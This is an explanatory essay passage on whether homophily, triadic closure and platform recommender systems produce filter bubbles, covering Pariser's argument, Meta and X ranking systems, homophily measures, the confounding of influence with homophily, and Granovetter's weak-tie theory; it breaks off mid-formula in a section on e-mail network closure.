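# Homophily, triadic closure and the filter bubble: what network-formation models predict about recommended content

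## The filter bubble argument and how a platform decides what people see

Network scientists describe a social network as a graph, with a node for each person and an edge between any two people who have a tie. On a social media platform, the nodes are accounts, the edges are friendships or follows, and the graph is called the follow network. A Facebook friendship runs both ways, but a follow on X (formerly Twitter) runs one way, so a person can see daily posts from someone who has never heard of them. Sociologists have long observed two patterns in how social networks form. Homophily means that ties join similar people more often than would be expected by chance. Triadic closure means that two people with a friend in common are more likely to become tied.

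Since about 2010, homophily and triadic closure have both been used to explain the filter bubble, a narrowed range of content that results from automatic personalization. Recommender systems do this personalization by predicting what each person will engage with and selecting accounts or posts accordingly. The usual explanation is roughly that people connect to people like themselves, their friends' friends are like them too, and the software supplies more of the same, so the range of what anyone sees shrinks. This explanation combines several claims, some about people and some about software, and they need not all be true of the same platform.

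### Pariser's claim

Eli Pariser, an American activist who had run the campaign group MoveOn.org, published the book *The Filter Bubble* in May 2011. In an interview with The Marginalian that month, also titled *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he defined the term as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which is unique to each person and built by their personalized filters. Someone who buys a partisan newspaper knows what they have picked, but Pariser complained that the user of a personalized site neither decides what gets in nor sees what the filter leaves out.

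Pariser's best-known example comes from his own Facebook page. A progressive, he had made a point of befriending conservatives, and one day he noticed that they had disappeared from his feed. In a TED talk that year, *Beware online "filter bubbles"*, he said Facebook's software had detected that he clicked more on his liberal friends' links and had removed the conservatives without asking him. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, he added that his clicks had also favoured entertainment, including cat videos. His follow network was probably more mixed than most people's, and he was still friends with the conservatives, so the narrowing he described happened entirely in the ranking of posts.

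Pariser's other stock example fits homophily even less well. Two friends searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill; one got news of the spill and the other got investment information. His book describes the two as much alike, both educated, left-leaning women from the Northeast. An explanation based on similarity would predict that similar people see similar things, but these two did not.

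In a May 2011 *New York Times* article, excerpted in Who Built America?'s *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser argued that democracy depends on citizens engaging with multiple viewpoints, and that personalization limits this when it returns only what fits a person's established view.

Before the term "filter bubble" existed, the technologist Nicholas Negroponte looked forward in 1995 to a "Daily Me", an online newspaper that would fit each reader's interests, and in 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned about the same prospect in *Republic.com*. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, follows the idea from there and notes that Pariser began with search engines but by 2015 was writing mainly about the Facebook feed. Bruns also cites three 2018 studies that count against the search version. They covered Google Search and Google News in the United States and Germany, and found that people with different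 politics saw largely overlapping results.

Researchers still disagree about filter bubbles on social media. Bruns regards the evidence for them as scant. But González-Bailón and colleagues found in 2023 that ideological segregation on Facebook was high and rose further after algorithmic curation, as Solomon Messing, a former Facebook researcher, points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*.

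In The Markup's *Popping the Filter Bubble* (2021), Pariser called his original idea too centred on content, which he suspected is a layer on top of people's relationships. He still held platforms partly responsible, because their recommendations influence which community a person falls into. This revised view is much closer to network-formation theory than his 2011 version.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

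An echo chamber is a set of like-minded people who mostly hear each other. The term describes people and their ties, whereas "filter bubble" describes what software shows one person. Kitchens, Johnson and Gray (2020), in *Understanding Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles*, trace the difference to what the two main writers on the subject feared. Sunstein worried that groups whose members talk only among themselves would grow more extreme. Pariser worried that a person alone with a private stream of information would be badly informed, even without group pressure.

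Alatawi, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media*, also distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles by the attitudes of the people in them. Members of an echo chamber distrust and exclude outsiders, so contrary evidence may only harden their views. People in a filter bubble have simply not encountered the other side's arguments, and might accept them if they did.

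Echo chambers and filter bubbles can occur separately. A mailing list of like-minded people can be an echo chamber with no filter, delivering every message in order of arrival. Someone whose friends are evenly split in their views is in a filter bubble if their ranked feed shows only the friends who agree with them.

Usage varies, and many writers treat "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" as synonyms. Bruns proposes testable definitions: an echo chamber arises when a group's members choose to connect mainly with each other, and a filter bubble when they choose to communicate mainly with each other. Neither definition mentions software, and neither covers the conservatives who vanished from Pariser's feed. The older sense of "filter bubble" is more useful for a question about recommender systems because it includes automatic filtering.

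### What a platform can do

A large platform runs many algorithms. Three of their tasks matter here: suggesting accounts, ranking posts from followed accounts, and inserting posts from accounts a person does not follow. Meta runs a separate system for each task on Facebook.

An account recommender suggests whom to follow or befriend. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, the software gathers candidate profiles, which can include friends of a person's existing friends and members of the same groups. It then scores each profile by how likely the person is to engage with it, and removes any that may violate the platform's rules. The scoring draws on several predictions, including whether the person will send a friend request and whether the other will accept. One listed signal is the ratio of mutual friends to total friends. X bases its account suggestions on uploaded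 contacts, location and activity, including whom a person already follows. A suggestion changes the follow network only if somebody acts on it, but the new edge can then supply posts for years.

Feed ranking means choosing and ordering the posts a person is shown. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, Facebook first gathers everything shared by the person's friends, followed Pages and joined groups, except posts flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model then picks roughly 500 of these posts, and the system predicts how the person will respond to each and sorts them by score. Meta also tries to keep the feed balanced, but the balance it describes is between formats. For example, it avoids showing several videos in a row.

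Ranking of this kind can bury posts from accounts a user follows, but it cannot introduce new accounts. How much this matters depends on how far people scroll. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites a figure Instagram reported for 2016, when its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds. With the other 70% unseen, the order of the feed in practice determines which posts people see.

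An out-of-network post is one that a platform shows to someone who does not follow its author. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* draws on a portion of Facebook's public content and ranks it by signals such as how the person has engaged with similar material. According to Meta's *Our approach to explaining ranking*, the feed combines this system's output with that of the system for connected posts, plus advertisements and other features. X's *Our approach to recommendations* describes a "For You" tab that mixes posts from followed and unfollowed accounts, and a "Following" tab that shows only posts from followed ones. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the code X released in January 2026 also combines posts from followed accounts with posts that machine learning finds elsewhere on the platform.

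In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan distinguishes three idealized designs. Under a subscription model, people see what the accounts they subscribe to have posted. Under a network model, they also see what those accounts reshare, so a post can travel from person to person. Under an algorithmic model, they see whatever the software predicts they will engage with, regardless of who wrote it. TikTok's "For You" page is a well-known example. Real platforms mix all three, but Narayanan describes them as having moved through these designs in that order over two decades, with Facebook and Instagram in the middle of the last shift when he wrote.

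### The argument, premise by premise

Jiang, Karami and colleagues (2021), in *Mechanisms and Attributes of Echo Chambers in Social Media*, give a fairly typical version of the argument. They call recommender algorithms the main cause of the spread of echo chambers, and hold that these algorithms, homophily and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing opinions) reinforce one another in feedback loops. With triadic closure added and the steps separated, it reads:

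1. People follow people like themselves.
2. New ties form among friends of friends, so circles stay closed.
3. The feed shows what followed accounts post.
4. Similar people post similar content.
5. The recommender system pushes the same way.

So feeds narrow.

Premises 1 and 2, homophily and triadic closure, could both hold on a platform with no personalization. Premises 1, 3 and 4 together are enough to produce a narrow feed, but if nothing else changes, the feed stays equally narrow over time. It narrows further only if new ties are more one-sided than the old ones (premise 2) or the software grows more selective as it learns (premise 5). Without premise 5, the result may be an echo chamber, but it is not a filter bubble, because no automatic system has done any narrowing.

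Premise 3 is almost exactly true of a subscription feed, partly true of Facebook and mostly false of TikTok. Where it is false, the first two premises bear less directly on what people see, though they may still matter indirectly. For example, X recommends posts partly based on what people in a user's network like and which accounts they follow, so the follow network can affect which posts a user sees from outside it.

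Premise 4 is plausible for political posts but doubtful for other posts. Bruns describes an analysis of Facebook that the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* commissioned before the 2017 German election. Followers of the main parties' pages shared many non-political interests and met on pages about news, entertainment and sport. Only followers of the far-right AfD differed much from this pattern.

Bruns also doubts that ordinary homophily is strong enough to make people's information diverge noticeably. He argues that people would have to both seek out the like-minded and avoid everybody else. He cites a 2016 Pew survey in which only 23% of Facebook users and 17% of Twitter users thought that most people in their networks held political beliefs similar to their own. These figures reflect users' impressions rather than counts of ties, and people may know little about the politics of most of their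 contacts.

### A person who follows ten accounts

Suppose a platform's users fall into two groups of equal size, and one person follows ten accounts, eight from their own group and two from the other. The cross-group share is the fraction of a person's ties, or of the posts they see, that come from the other group. This person's ties have a cross-group share of 0.2, while someone who followed accounts at random would have a share of about 0.5. Kitchens and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found a similar split among 10.1 million American Facebook users who stated their ideology, with more than 80% of friendships joining people of the same political affiliation.

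Let each of the ten accounts post ten times a day. That makes 100 posts, 20 of them from the other group. If the person reads 30 in order of arrival, about 6 will come from the other group, and the share among posts seen is 0.2 again. Each of the platform's actions can change these numbers:

- **Suggesting accounts.** If the person accepts one suggestion from their own group, the share of ties falls to 2/11, about 0.18. If the new account belongs to the other group, the share rises to 3/11, about 0.27.
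- **Ranking followed posts.** The share of ties stays at 0.2, but the 30 posts at the top could include none from the other group or all 20 of them. The share of posts seen could therefore lie anywhere from 0 to about 0.67.
- **Inserting out-of-network posts.** Suppose the platform adds 20 such posts to the 30 in order of arrival. If all 20 come from the person's own group, the share falls to 6/50, or 0.12. If they come equally from both groups, it rises to 16/50, or 0.32.

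This arithmetic shows what is possible and does not estimate what any platform does. Even so, none of the three actions has a built-in direction. Premise 5 is an empirical claim about which candidates the software picks and how it scores them.

### Narrow in what respect?

A feed can be narrow because it covers few topics, draws on few sources, or contains few opposing views. These can change independently, even in opposite directions. If the person in the example follows ten more accounts, all from their own group, the number of sources doubles while the cross-group share of ties falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the two accounts from the other group switch from politics to recipes, the share stays the same but the opposing views disappear. Pariser was concerned about topics as well as views. He worried that people would click on gossip and miss news of the war in Afghanistan, which is a loss whatever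 their politics.

Calling a feed "narrow" also requires something to compare it with. Kitchens and colleagues object that neither Sunstein nor Pariser specified how much opposing information a person should consume, which makes it nearly impossible to show that anyone is in a bubble. In the example, a feed with a cross-group share of 0.3 is narrower than the population (0.5) but broader than the person's own choice of accounts (0.2). Somebody asking what the software contributed would compare the feed with the person's own choices, while somebody worried about democracy might prefer to compare it with the population.

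Kitchens and colleagues measured the diversity of news sources and their partisan slant separately, using more than four years of web browsing by nearly 200,000 American adults. More Facebook use was associated with a more diverse set of sources but also a shift toward more partisan ones. More Reddit use was associated with more diverse sources and a shift toward moderate ones, while Twitter use was associated with little or no change in either. These are associations, and they concern the news sites people visited, not the posts in their feeds. Even so, the Facebook result means that the number of sources people use can't be taken as a measure of their exposure to the other side.

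## Homophily in social networks

Decades of research support Premise 1 of the filter bubble argument, that people follow people like themselves. In the 1920s and 1930s, social scientists found that schoolchildren made friends more often with children of similar backgrounds, and in 1954 the sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton named the pattern "homophily". McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001), in *Birds of a Feather*, reviewed the studies that followed and found homophily in marriage, friendship, work and advice, and even among people who merely appear together in public. In the United States, race and ethnicity divided people's networks most, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender in roughly that order. In one national survey, only 8% of adults who named at least two confidants named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of the share that random choice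 would produce.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns offline ties, which take more effort than clicking "follow". McPherson and colleagues found that homophily is stronger when two people are tied in several ways, for example as both neighbours and colleagues. A follow is a single tie that takes little effort, so it may show less homophily than a friendship.

### Measuring homophily against chance

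Some ties between similar people would form by chance, so counting them is not enough to show homophily. The usual test comes from David Easley and Jon Kleinberg's textbook *Networks, Crowds, and Markets* (2010). Suppose a fraction p of the people in a network belong to one group and the remaining fraction, q = 1 − p, belong to another. If group membership had no bearing on who is tied to whom, the probability that a tie's first end is in the first group and its second end is in the second would be pq, and the probability of the reverse would be the same. The expected fraction of ties that cross between the groups would therefore be 2pq, and a fraction well below that is evidence of homophily.

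University at Albany's *Networks and their Surrounding Contexts*, a set of course notes, applies the test to nine schoolchildren, six boys and three girls, with 18 friendships among them. Here 2pq is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 4/9, so about 8 of the 18 friendships should join a boy and a girl. Only 5 do. (The formula is an approximation that suits large networks. Among nine children, exactly half of the 36 possible pairs are mixed, so the true expectation is 9.)

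In the example of the person who follows ten accounts, the two groups are equal in size, so 2pq is 0.5, while that person's cross-group share is 0.2. If everybody on the platform had a similar mix of follows, the network would be strongly homophilous. One person's follows are weaker evidence, since somebody who chose ten accounts by tossing a coin would follow two or fewer from the other group about 5% of the time.

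Unequal group sizes complicate the comparison. If 90% of users belong to one group, the expected cross-group share, 2pq, is 0.18. But a majority member who follows accounts at random will have a cross-group share of about 0.1, and a minority member about 0.9. So a majority member whose follows are 90% from their own group shows no homophily, while a minority member whose follows are split evenly shows a good deal. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, list sixteen ways to measure homophily and fault several on these grounds. They consider the simplest, the fraction of ties that stay within a group, unreliable for comparing networks because it depends so heavily on group sizes.

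McPherson and colleagues use the term "baseline homophily" for the similarity that group sizes alone produce, and "inbreeding homophily" for any similarity beyond that. A member of a large majority can therefore have a narrow feed even on a platform where nobody prefers similar people and no software selects what users see.

### Preference and opportunity

Homophily well above the baseline does not necessarily mean that people prefer others like themselves. *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009) gives the example of high school teachers, who are disproportionately women, and investment bankers, who are disproportionately men. If people in both professions made friends among their colleagues without regard to gender, their friendships would still be homophilous by gender.

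Suppose a school and a bank have equally many employees, the school's staff is 80% women and the bank's is 80% men, and everyone makes friends at random within their own workplace. Then 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of friendships in each workplace will be between a man and a woman. If people made friends at random across both workplaces, the share would be 2pq = 50%. The gap between 50% and 32% is induced homophily, which comes from whom people have the opportunity to meet. If the actual share were 20%, the remaining gap of 12 percentage points would be choice homophily, which comes from people preferring similar others.

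Preference and opportunity are hard to separate, because people partly choose where they will meet others. Kossinets and Watts point out that students apply to elite universities to have elite classmates, though most people never have that option. They studied the e-mail of 30,396 people at a large American university over one academic year. Very similar pairs were more likely than average to form new ties, but shared friends and activities heavily restricted the pool from which people chose. Kossinets and Watts concluded that preference and opportunity reinforce each other, so even a modest preference can grow into strong homophily.

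On a social media platform, the software creates some of the opportunities to form ties. If an account recommender mostly suggests accounts from a person's own group, and the person accepts suggestions regardless of group, the resulting homophily is induced, even though every follow was voluntary. Premise 1 can therefore be true partly because of the recommender system, which the filter bubble argument does not introduce until premise 5.

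### Schelling's segregation model

In the early 1970s the economist Thomas Schelling showed that strong sorting can also arise from weak preferences. His model places two types of agent on a grid representing a city, with some cells left empty. A cell away from the edge has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. Each agent wants at least t neighbours of its own type and moves to another cell if it has fewer. Agents keep moving in rounds until all are satisfied, which may never happen.

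The University of Toronto's *Social and Information Networks* (2024), another set of course notes, reproduces the textbook's simulations on a grid of 150 by 150 cells, with 10,000 agents of each type and 2,500 empty cells. With t = 3, an agent is satisfied even if five of its eight neighbours are of the other type. On a random starting grid of this density, roughly 23% of agents have fewer than three neighbours of their own type, so most are already satisfied. After about 50 rounds, when all agents were satisfied, the grid had separated into large single-type regions, and many agents had no neighbours of the other type. With t = 4, the regions kept growing over hundreds of rounds.

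The sorting comes from a chain reaction. When an agent leaves, each similar agent around it loses one same-type neighbour, which can push some of them below the threshold and make them leave too. Well-mixed arrangements that satisfy everyone exist, but simulations that start from a random grid rarely reach them.

A cross-group share of 0.2 therefore doesn't show that people want 80% of their contacts to be like themselves; they may want a much smaller share. But the model is a poor guide to how a follow network sorts. An agent on the grid has at most eight neighbours and must leave all of them to get new ones, whereas a person who wants three like-minded accounts can follow three and keep everyone else. One person's unfollowing also changes other people's feeds very little, so it is less likely to set off a chain reaction. The model fits attention better than follows, because attention is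 much more limited.

### Selection and influence

Homophily can arise through what sociologists call selection, in which people form ties with others who are already similar to them, or through social influence, in which people grow more like those they are already tied to. Homophily on fixed traits such as age and ethnicity must come from selection or opportunity, but influence can also produce homophily on opinions and interests, which are the traits that affect what people post.

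A third possibility is that something else produces both the tie and the similarity. In an example from the University of Toronto notes, Alejandro and Betty, strangers with no interest in politics, both go to a political rally because a popular entertainer is performing there. They become friends and more politically active. Neither selected the other for their politics or influenced the other.

For the filter bubble argument, selection and influence differ in when people become similar. If similarity comes from selection, a one-sided feed reflects views that people already held, whereas if it comes from influence, the feed can itself make people, and then their posts, more alike.

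The University of Toronto notes also cover a 2008 study in which Crandall and colleagues tried to observe both processes among Wikipedia editors. Wikipedia suited the study because it records and timestamps every edit and every message on editors' talk pages. The researchers measured the similarity of two editors with a small variation on this ratio: the number of articles both had edited, divided by the number that at least one of them had edited. If one editor has worked on 20 articles and another on 30, with 10 in common, their similarity is 10/40, or 0.25. For each pair who ever communicated, the researchers set time zero at the first message and advanced the clock by one whenever either editor did anything. They then averaged the similarity curves of all the pairs.

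Average similarity rose fastest just before the first message, then kept rising more slowly for a long time. The textbook interprets the rise before contact as selection and the rise after it as influence.

Both readings are open to doubt. Editors usually meet on the articles they are editing, so a burst of shared editing just before first contact may reflect how they met rather than whom they preferred. The continued rise afterwards might have happened even if they had never exchanged a message, because two people interested in, say, railway history might have worked through the same articles anyway.

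### Why observation cannot separate them

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that if people form ties based on traits a researcher has not measured, and those traits also affect their behaviour, then no amount of observational data can separate homophily from influence without strong extra assumptions.

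Shalizi and Thomas illustrate the problem with two friends, Ian and Joey. Joey jumps off a bridge, and later Ian does too. Ian may have copied Joey. Or the two may have become friends through a shared love of roller coasters, which came from a taste for thrills that also leads people to jump off bridges. Suppose a researcher knows who is friends with whom and who jumped when, but has no measure of thrill-seeking. The proof then runs as follows:

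1. Joey's jump is evidence that Joey is a thrill-seeker.
2. Because thrill-seekers befriend each other, and Joey and Ian are friends, Joey's thrill-seeking is evidence that Ian is a thrill-seeker.
3. Ian's thrill-seeking makes it more likely that Ian will jump.

So Joey's earlier jump predicts Ian's later one whether or not Joey had any influence, and exactly the same records can arise either way. Data on Ian's past behaviour or on a third friend do not solve the problem, because the unmeasured trait still links Ian and Joey.

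Some researchers hoped that one-way friendships would help separate influence from homophily. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, whereas a shared trait should affect both equally. Christakis and Fowler used this reasoning in a well-known 2007 study, which concluded that obesity spreads between friends. Shalizi and Thomas tested the reasoning on a simulated network of 400 people in which an unmeasured trait drove everyone's behaviour and nobody influenced anybody. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the named friend still appeared to affect the namer more than the namer affected the friend.

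The most direct way to separate homophily from influence is to measure the hidden traits, or at least those that affect either ties or behaviour, though researchers can seldom be sure they have found them all. An experiment avoids the problem because chance decides who is exposed to what. Platforms can run such experiments easily, for example by showing a post to a random half of an author's followers. Shalizi and Thomas also suggest using the clusters in a network as a stand-in for the hidden traits, and calculating bounds on how large the influence could be. McFowland and Shalizi developed the idea of using clusters in a 2023 paper that infers people's hidden positions from the network itself.

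In *Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily*, Clark (2026) asks how strong hidden homophily would have to be to explain away an apparent influence. Clark's test case is the US House of Representatives, which rejected a bank bailout in September 2008 and passed an amended version four days later, after 58 members had switched from no to yes. Members' votes seemed to follow those of the colleagues they were connected to. This finding holds if Clark assumes mild hidden homophily, but not if the homophily is moderate or strong.

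Influence and homophily are also hard to separate in social media feeds. Sharma and Cosley (2016), in *Distinguishing between Personal Preferences and Social Influence in Online Activity Feeds*, note that both are at work when a person copies something a friend did in a feed. Shalizi (2025), in *Homophily and Influence in Social Networks*, an annotated reading list, has no doubt that social influence happens, but thinks most social-scientific studies of it provide no information at all. So when two accounts that follow each other post similar things, we can't tell from the similarity alone whether the feed contributed to it.

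### Do similar people post similar things?

Lazarsfeld and Merton distinguished status homophily, based on traits such as age, sex, religion and education, from value homophily, based on attitudes and beliefs. The strongest evidence for premise 1 is for status homophily. Premise 4 holds that similar people post similar content, but whether status homophily affects the opinions in a feed depends on how much the status groups differ in opinion.

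Suppose a platform has two groups of equal size, and a fraction a of a person's own group and a fraction b of the other group hold some view. If everyone posts equally often about the subject, and people choose accounts within each group without regard to the view, then someone whose follows are 80% from their own group will see the view in 0.8a + 0.2b of the posts on it in their feed. Across the whole platform, the fraction is 0.5a + 0.5b, so the difference is 0.3(a − b).

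| Own group holding the view | Other group holding the view | Posts on the platform with the view | Posts in the feed with the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 74% |
| 100% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

In the top row, the person's follows are just as homophilous as in the other rows, but the feed is no narrower in opinion than the platform. This is likely when the groups are, say, two schools and the subject is a tax law. In the bottom row, the view itself defines the groups, as when the groups are supporters of different parties and the posts are about which party to vote for. Political homophily therefore narrows political feeds almost by definition, while homophily by age, school or gender narrows them only as much as those traits predict politics. McPherson and colleagues caution that shared values often come from shared social position,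 so a and b will seldom be exactly equal.

Influence could also make a and b diverge over time, even on subjects unrelated to what defines the groups. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a small network with two homophilous clusters and assigned each person one of two options by a fair coin toss. At each step, one randomly chosen person nearly always copied a random neighbour's choice. Within a few hundred steps the clusters favoured different options, although group membership had no effect on anyone's taste. Later in the same run the association reversed. In a comparable network without homophily, the differences between the groups stayed much smaller. People don't copy their friends this mechanically, so the simulation shows only that premise 4 could become true of music or slang without any underlying difference between the groups.

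### A feed with no algorithm

If a platform delivers every post from every followed account, and all accounts post equally often, the person who follows ten accounts gets a feed with the same cross-group share as their follows, 0.2. Random follows would give 0.5, so homophily has cut the other group's expected share by three-fifths without any algorithm.

An unranked feed gives more space to accounts that post more often, so its makeup depends on posting rates as well as on whom a person follows. If the two accounts from the other group each post 40 times a day while the remaining eight each post 10 times, the feed contains 80 posts from each group and the other group's share rises to 0.5. If the two each post only twice a day, their share falls to 4 posts in 84, or about 0.05.

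On Facebook and X, people may follow accounts that the platform suggested, so the share of an unranked feed that comes from other groups cannot be used to measure what they would have chosen on their own.

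## Triadic closure in social networks

Premise 2 of the filter bubble argument is that new ties form among friends of friends. If B and C are both friends of A but not of each other, the three form a wedge. Triadic closure adds the missing tie and turns the wedge into a triangle. On a platform with one-way follows, the equivalent occurs when C follows B, B follows A, and C then follows A too.

Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Strong and Weak Ties*, the third chapter of their textbook, use the clustering coefficient to measure how closed a person's circle is. It is the fraction of pairs of a person's friends who are friends with each other. In their example, A has four friends, B, C, D and E, who form six pairs. At first only C and D are friends, so A's clustering coefficient is 1/6. Later B befriends C, and D befriends E. Three of the six pairs are now friends, so the coefficient rises to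 1/2, although A still has the same four friends.

Real social networks are far more clustered than random ones. In the university e-mail network that Kossinets and Watts studied, the average clustering coefficient was 0.096, while a random network with as many people and ties would have had about 0.0005. That is a ratio of about 190. (Kossinets and Watts put it at more than 2,000, but their own figures don't give that.)

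### Why friends of friends connect

Easley and Kleinberg give three reasons for triadic closure. The first is opportunity, since B and C are likely to meet if A spends time with both of them. The second is trust. Sharing a friend gives B and C some reason to trust each other that strangers lack, and if one cheats the other, their mutual friends may hear of it. The third is incentive, since A may find it stressful to have friends who are not friends with each other and so have a motive to bring them together.

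The evidence for incentive is the weakest. Easley and Kleinberg cite Bearman and Moody's finding that teenage girls with a low clustering coefficient were significantly more likely to have contemplated suicide. That fits the idea that disconnected friends are a source of stress, but a girl in distress may also find it harder to keep a close-knit group. In *Experimental evidence confirms that triadic social balance can be achieved through dyadic interactions*, Galesic, Olsson and colleagues (2025) followed 480 people interacting in groups and found that balanced triads (roughly, those in which a friend's friend is also a friend) can emerge even if people attend only to their own direct relationships. Triangles alone are therefore not evidence that people were bothered by having disconnected friends.

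On a social media platform, the opportunity for triadic closure can come from a reshared post, a comment thread or an account suggestion. Trust can come from a profile line that names mutual followers. Incentive probably matters less, because following two people who don't get along doesn't require spending time with them together.

### Local bridges and weak ties

In the late 1960s, the sociologist Mark Granovetter interviewed people who had recently changed jobs. Many had heard about the new job through someone they knew, often an acquaintance rather than a close friend. This was odd, because close friends have more reason to help. Granovetter used triadic closure to explain it.

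A bridge is a tie that is the only path between its two ends. Bridges must be very rare in large networks, because another path nearly always exists. Local bridges, which are ties whose two ends have no neighbour in common, occur more often. If A and B lose such a tie, the shortest path between them becomes at least three steps long, and network scientists call the length of that path the span of the local bridge. A tie is a local bridge exactly when it belongs to no triangle, so triadic closure tends to eliminate local bridges. As soon as one of A's friends befriends B, the tie between A and B stops being a local bridge.

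Granovetter then divided ties into strong ones (close friends) and weak ones (acquaintances). Opportunity, trust and incentive all have a stronger effect when A is close to both B and C, and Granovetter turned this tendency into a strict rule, the Strong Triadic Closure Property. A person satisfies it if any two people with whom they have strong ties also have a tie to each other, strong or weak.

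It follows that if A satisfies this property and has at least two strong ties, every local bridge from A must be a weak tie. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the tie between A and B is a local bridge and is strong.
2. A has another strong tie, to somebody we can call C.
3. By the Strong Triadic Closure Property, B and C must be tied.
4. C is then a neighbour of both A and B, so the tie between A and B is not a local bridge after all.

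The strong triadic closure property is unlikely to hold for everyone in a large network, and Easley and Kleinberg compare assuming it does to ignoring air resistance in an introductory physics course. A looser version is that two people with a strong tie usually come to have mutual friends, so the ties that reach distant parts of a network are mostly weak.

This would explain how acquaintances helped the job-seekers. A person's close friends mostly know one another and hear the same things, so they have little new to tell that person. An acquaintance across a local bridge knows other people and hears about other vacancies.

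Suppose a person follows eight accounts from their own group, which all follow one another, and two outsiders, who have no ties to the eight or to each other. Ignoring the direction of follows, 28 of the 45 possible pairs among these ten accounts are tied, so the person's clustering coefficient is about 0.62. The person's ties to the two outsiders are local bridges. If the person unfollows both outsiders, the coefficient rises to 1 and the cross-group share of their ties falls to zero.

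But local bridges and cross-group ties are different. If one of the two outsiders were a cousin in another city who belonged to the person's own group, the tie would still be a local bridge. The cousin would bring news that the eight did not have, but perhaps no opposing views. A friend from the other group who is also friends with all eight would add to the cross-group share, but the person's tie to that friend would not be a local bridge.

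### Tie strength in phone records

Testing Granovetter's theory on a large scale requires a measure of how close a tie is to being a local bridge. Easley and Kleinberg use neighbourhood overlap, which for a tie between A and B is the number of people tied to both divided by the number tied to at least one, not counting A and B themselves. The overlap is 1/6 if A and B have six other friends between them and share one, and zero if the tie is a local bridge.

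Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues (2007), in *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks*, analysed 18 weeks of mobile phone records covering about 20% of one country's population. They counted two people as tied if each had called the other at least once, and measured the strength of the tie by the total length of their calls. The network had 4.6 million people and 7 million ties. As Granovetter's theory predicts, stronger ties had more overlap, meaning that the two people shared a larger proportion of their contacts. This held for about 95% of ties, all but the very strongest. The relationship disappeared when the researchers randomly reassigned the tie strengths.

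Onnela and colleagues then deleted ties one by one and tracked the largest connected part of the network, which initially contained 84% of the people. It shrank gradually when they deleted the strongest ties first, but when they started with the weakest, it suddenly broke up after about 80% of the ties had gone. Strong ties are mostly inside close-knit communities, where other paths can replace them, whereas weak ties connect the communities to each other.

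The last part of the study is less favourable to Granovetter. The researchers simulated the spread of a piece of news from one randomly chosen person, with the chance of its passing along a tie proportional to the time the two people spent on the phone. The news kept getting stuck inside communities, and most people first heard it over ties of intermediate strength, with roughly 100 seconds of calls in 18 weeks. Strong ties led mainly to people in the same community, who had little access to anything new. Weak ties can lead to new information, but people connected by them talked too seldom to pass much of it on.

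In a second simulation, every tie had the same strength. The news travelled much faster, and most people first heard it over ties that were weak in the real data. An unranked feed is closer to this second simulation, because it shows a former colleague's post just as it shows a best friend's, and people can follow the news of many friends they never write to. This suggests that weak ties matter more for news in a follow network than over the phone, unless feed ranking favours close contacts. But this was a simulation, and people do not pass on news in strict proportion to how long they talk.

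### Activities as part of the network

People meet through shared friends, but also through activities, groups and places, such as classes, workplaces and clubs. Sociologists call each of these a focus. The University of Toronto notes describe a social-affiliation network, a graph with one kind of node for people and another for foci. Its edges connect friends to each other and people to the foci they take part in.

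The notes illustrate this with four people, Anna, Bob, Claire and Daniel, a karate club, and a group of literacy volunteers. Suppose that Bob is friends with Anna and with Claire, who do not know each other. Anna and Daniel both belong to the karate club but have never spoken. New edges can then form in three ways:

- **Triadic closure.** Anna and Claire become friends through Bob.
- **Focal closure.** Anna and Daniel become friends through the karate club.
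- **Membership closure.** Bob joins the karate club because Anna is in it.

In triadic, focal and membership closure, two nodes that share a neighbour become directly connected. The three processes differ only in which of the nodes are people. Focal closure resembles selection, and membership closure resembles social influence.

One closure can also lead to another. Once Bob has joined the karate club and Anna has befriended Daniel, Bob and Daniel share both a friend and a focus. If they become friends too, we can't tell from the graph whether the friendship formed through Anna or through the club.

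On a social media platform, a focus could be a Facebook group, a hashtag or a video that two strangers both comment on. Focal closure therefore does not require mutual friends, and it can connect people who are far apart in the follow network.

### Closure in a university's e-mail

To measure triadic closure, researchers need to observe a network at two or more times. *Link Formation in Online Data*, another course handout, from the University at Albany, describes a method that starts from two snapshots. Among pairs of people who have exactly k friends in common but are not tied to each other in the first snapshot, T(k) is the fraction who are tied in the second. If 10,000 untied pairs have two friends in common, and 50 of them are tied by the second snapshot, T(2) is 0.005.

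In *Empirical Analysis of an Evolving Social Network* (2006), Kossinets and Watts applied this idea to a year of e-mail among 43,553 students and staff at a large university, a community they later used to study homophily. They counted two people as tied if each had written to the other in the previous 60 days. They knew which classes each student took, but not what the messages said. Their closure results come from the 22,611 students.

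Students with a mutual acquaintance were about 30 times as likely to form a tie as students one step further apart. Sharing a class made a new tie about 3 times as likely between students who already had a mutual acquaintance, and about 140 times as likely between those who did not. One shared class had roughly the same effect as one mutual acquaintance, so either could largely substitute for the other. Among students with six or more mutual acquaintances, sharing a class made no difference.

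Additional friends and additional classes had different effects. The University of Toronto notes compare the data with a simple model in which each of k mutual friends independently has a small probability p of bringing a pair together. The probability that none of them does so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

T(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

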